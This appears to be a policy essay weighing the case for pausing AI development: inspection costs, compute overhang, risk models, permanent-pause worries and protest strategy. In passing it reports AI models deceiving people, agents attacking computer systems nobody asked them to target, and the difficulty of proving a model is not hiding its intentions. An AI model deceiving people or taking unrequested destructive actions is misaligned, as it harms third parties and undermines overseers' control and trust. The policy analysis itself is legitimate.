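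The AI Futures Project still wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause could erase that lead if negotiations took longer.

### Everyone: harder to police over time

A pause by all leading developers wouldn't give anyone the lead, provided nobody cheated. Gan shows that cheating would become harder to prevent if companies kept adding chips during the pause. The later a country secretly resumed work, the faster it could progress, and the less time inspectors would have to notice. In Gan's example, a country that was behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed work at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

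At the start, a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, though a government that tried anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. As the time available shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more inspection, and after about 19 months this costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries in it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to sign. Limiting the supply of new chips should also help, since growth in computing power shortens the time available.

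Belrose expected people to set up illegal laboratories and train models on rented computers abroad, taking less care over safety than legal companies do. She also thought the least cautious researchers would be the first to leave for countries without a pause. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts study of nuclear power, doubts that much of the work would move. He argued in 2023 that clusters of innovative companies are hard to build, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation typically doesn't reappear in another country. Only one or a few companies can carry out some stages of making advanced chips, so governments could enforce a ban through them. But he acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and kept developing them.

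Many people in the AI industry want the means to slow development to be ready before anyone has to use them. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and they noted the intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Developing ways to count chips and inspect data centres doesn't stop anyone's AI work, so the arguments about rivals catching up don't apply. Ilya Sutskever, one of the signatories, warned that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

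### How large is the jump when a pause ends?

Belrose was especially worried about what she called a hardware overhang. Most proposals would stop developers from training larger models but not stop chip makers from improving chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and developers might use it all at once. Researchers would then face one large leap in AI's abilities instead of a series of small ones that they could have studied and corrected.

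A rough calculation shows what determines the size of the leap. Suppose that developers' effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, normally grows tenfold a year. Three things multiply together to produce that growth:

- Chips get cheaper, which contributes a factor of 1.32 a year at Belrose's rate.
- Better methods halve the computing needed every nine months, a factor of 2.52. This estimate comes from research on computer vision.
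- Companies triple their spending each year, which is an invented figure.

All developers then stop training larger models for two years. The lasting delay in the table is how far they remain, after catching up as much as they can, behind where they would have been without the pause.

| What continues during the pause | Jump at the end | Same as normal progress over | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
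| Chips, methods and spending | 100 times | 24 months | None |
| Chips and methods | 11 times | 12.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Chips only | 1.7 times | 3 months | 21 months |
| Nothing | None | 0 months | 24 months |

Whether a pause backfires depends almost entirely on which kinds of progress it allows to continue. Cheaper chips alone matter little. On these figures, even Belrose's sixteenfold gain after ten years equals only about 14 months of normal progress. The worst case is a ban on large training runs that lets companies keep building data centres and refining their methods on small models. Campaigners might see such a ban as a victory, but it could lead to a sudden leap in AI capabilities with no lasting delay. A stricter pause would avoid this, but governments would have to police research as well as computers.

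People who design slowdowns already worry that a slowdown could backfire. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period before a company can use a new model internally. The proposal exempts the training of the next model, partly because delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improved methods that nobody has yet put to use.

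It is also unclear whether a leap is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a year. Suppose developers make 12 months of progress in one month. If the monthly risk rises in proportion to speed, the total risk is the same as it would have been over the year. If it rises with the square of speed, the total is 12 times as large.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of development, and gets a result that Belrose would not have expected. His example covers an 18-month period that begins when AI automates the engineering side of AI research. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of a catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing, because developers then have four times the computing power and spend less time at each dangerous stage. A pause that begins after about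 month 13 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model is in use during that year. Gan accepts that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rises faster than speed, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Would safety researchers run out of things to study?

Belrose argued that researchers make AI safer by testing their ideas on real systems, and that a pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker models. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory, much of which turned out to be wrong. She feared that a pause would bring back those conditions.

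Amodei agrees with her about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks current models are worth studying because they are capable enough to deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

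The argument about research therefore gets weaker as models improve, since researchers could still study every existing model during a pause. It still has some force because the next generation may misbehave in ways that current models can't. Much depends on how quickly safety research pays off. In Gan's example, if safety research produced nothing, rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety work would raise the chance of a catastrophe by about five percentage points, because developers would spend longer at each dangerous stage.

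### Pauses that never end

In the same debate Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might become permanent. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. One of his examples was Germany's closure of its older reactors after Fukushima, which the government had intended to last three months. A pause on AI could drag on in the same way if developers had to prove that a system was not hiding its intentions, since nobody knows how to do that. The overhang would make the pause harder to end, because governments would be less willing to allow a larger expected leap in capabilities.

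Barnett thought that enforcing a ban for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, since better chips and methods would eventually let almost anyone train a powerful model. If that led to a permanent global tyranny, the pause would be self-defeating, at least for campaigners who want to protect humanity's long-term future. He also pointed to the medicines and wealth that people would lose, which is a drawback of a long pause but would not defeat its purpose.

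Heninger replied that societies often stifle a single industry while everything else carries on. No nuclear plant started after 1978 opened in the United States until 2023, because regulation made reactors too expensive, yet the country went on growing. Someone in 1978 might have guessed that such a long gap would take a nuclear war or a dictatorship. Heninger gives other examples, such as geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. As he says, his evidence mostly covers pauses of about 50 years, so it doesn't show what a pause of centuries would require.

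His nuclear example is good evidence that a country can stop a technology without becoming a police state. It is weaker evidence about AI, because low demand helped to end reactor orders, whereas AI companies badly want to build larger models. Stopping a technology can also be a serious mistake even if it doesn't lead to a police state.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, made an earlier case for slowing AI development in a December 2022 essay. She argued that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea too quickly, often because they assumed an arms race was unavoidable. Racing makes sense only if winning is worthwhile. If advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, including the people who build it, a government that understood this would not want to build it first.

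In Gan's example, each government values keeping an agreement at 2.5 and secretly breaking it at 3.2, assuming that one country racing alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance were above 34 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth less than keeping it, even without inspectors. Each government would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need a way to reassure each other. Persuading both governments that the danger is real could therefore help bring about a pause as much as better inspection would.

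### Bans in Congress and votes on data centres

Amodei supports slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and Reason magazine opposes it. Reason reported in November that the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalise AI that people already use.

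A ban that covered only American developers would be a one-country pause with no end date, so both Barnett's arguments and those about rivals would apply to it. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban more closely targets the danger that worries Amodei and the AI Futures Project, and it would leave most existing uses of AI alone.

AI safety campaigners could gain many allies by joining the opposition to data centres, but it is doubtful how much this would slow the dangerous part of AI development. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. Capital B, a news outlet, reports that opponents of data centres were concerned about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

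A blocked data centre may go to another town or country. Even if it is never built, the developer decides which uses of computing power to cut. In Gan's example, a developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power for making models more capable, 45 per cent for serving customers and 5 per cent for safety research. Suppose local opposition leaves it with 10 per cent less computing power than it planned. Capabilities research slows by about 5 per cent if the developer cuts everything equally, and doesn't slow if the whole cut comes from serving customers. If half of the cut comes from safety research, the developer eliminates that research.

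Local opposition to data centres could still do some good. If enough places refused them that computing power grew more slowly worldwide, a later pause would end with a smaller jump in AI capabilities, and inspectors would have more time to catch anyone violating it. Scattered local votes are unlikely to achieve that on their own.

The alliance could also end suddenly if a company paid for its own power plant, recycled its cooling water and offered the town lower bills. That would satisfy many of the voters without making the company's AI any safer.

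### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that abstract warnings about losing control of AI can't hold a popular AI safety movement together, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality or technology in general. He expected such causes, including environmental complaints, to gradually determine what the movement asked for, because they have clearer demands and visible victories.

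Leicht also thinks that organising the public would make its existing concern less persuasive. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He believes they did so partly because opposition to it seemed spontaneous. If wealthy funders had visibly organised the protests, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed all the opposition as manufactured. Organising the public might also hurt experts who advise governments, because opponents would blame them for whatever the most extreme protesters did. He prefers separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

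Defenders of protest, such as Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, answer that the existing path is riskier than a popular campaign. Leicht himself cites research suggesting that radical environmental groups can help moderate ones, as long as people see the two as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups would be seen that way, because many of them share funders.

A year later, expert opinion showed little sign of the damage he had feared. Although protesters had gone on hunger strike outside AI companies, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement about slowing down. That doesn't show that the protests helped. Amodei attributes his own change of mind to faster progress and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

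Leicht's alternative of narrow groups has the same weakness as an alliance with opponents of data centres. Both put effort into causes other than preventing a catastrophe. Narrow groups avoid being captured by such causes largely because they work on them from the start. A law against abusive images, for example, may be well worth passing, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

### What would change a pause campaigner's mind?

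PauseAI wants development of the most powerful AI systems to stop until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This gives the pause a condition for ending, which the Sierra Club's 1979 resolution against reactors lacked. But the condition doesn't specify what test a developer would have to pass, and PauseAI has little incentive to define one because it is named after its demand. It was easier to check whether the Future of Life Institute kept to its 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months.

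The AI Futures Project has gone further by saying what it would do if its preferred policy failed. Lifland writes that if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race regardless, American developers should resume work, as slowly as they could without losing. He thus accepts that a one-country pause can become harmful. Amodei, conversely, says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say there what evidence would convince him.

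Campaigners could protect themselves from lock-in by saying what would replace the thing they want to stop, a question the Sierra Club's rules on nuclear subsidies never explicitly addressed. Before demanding that a company or country pause, a group could publish its estimate of who would take the lead, how soon, and how careful they would be. It could also say how small a country's lead would have to be for the group to stop asking that country to pause alone and ask only for a joint pause.
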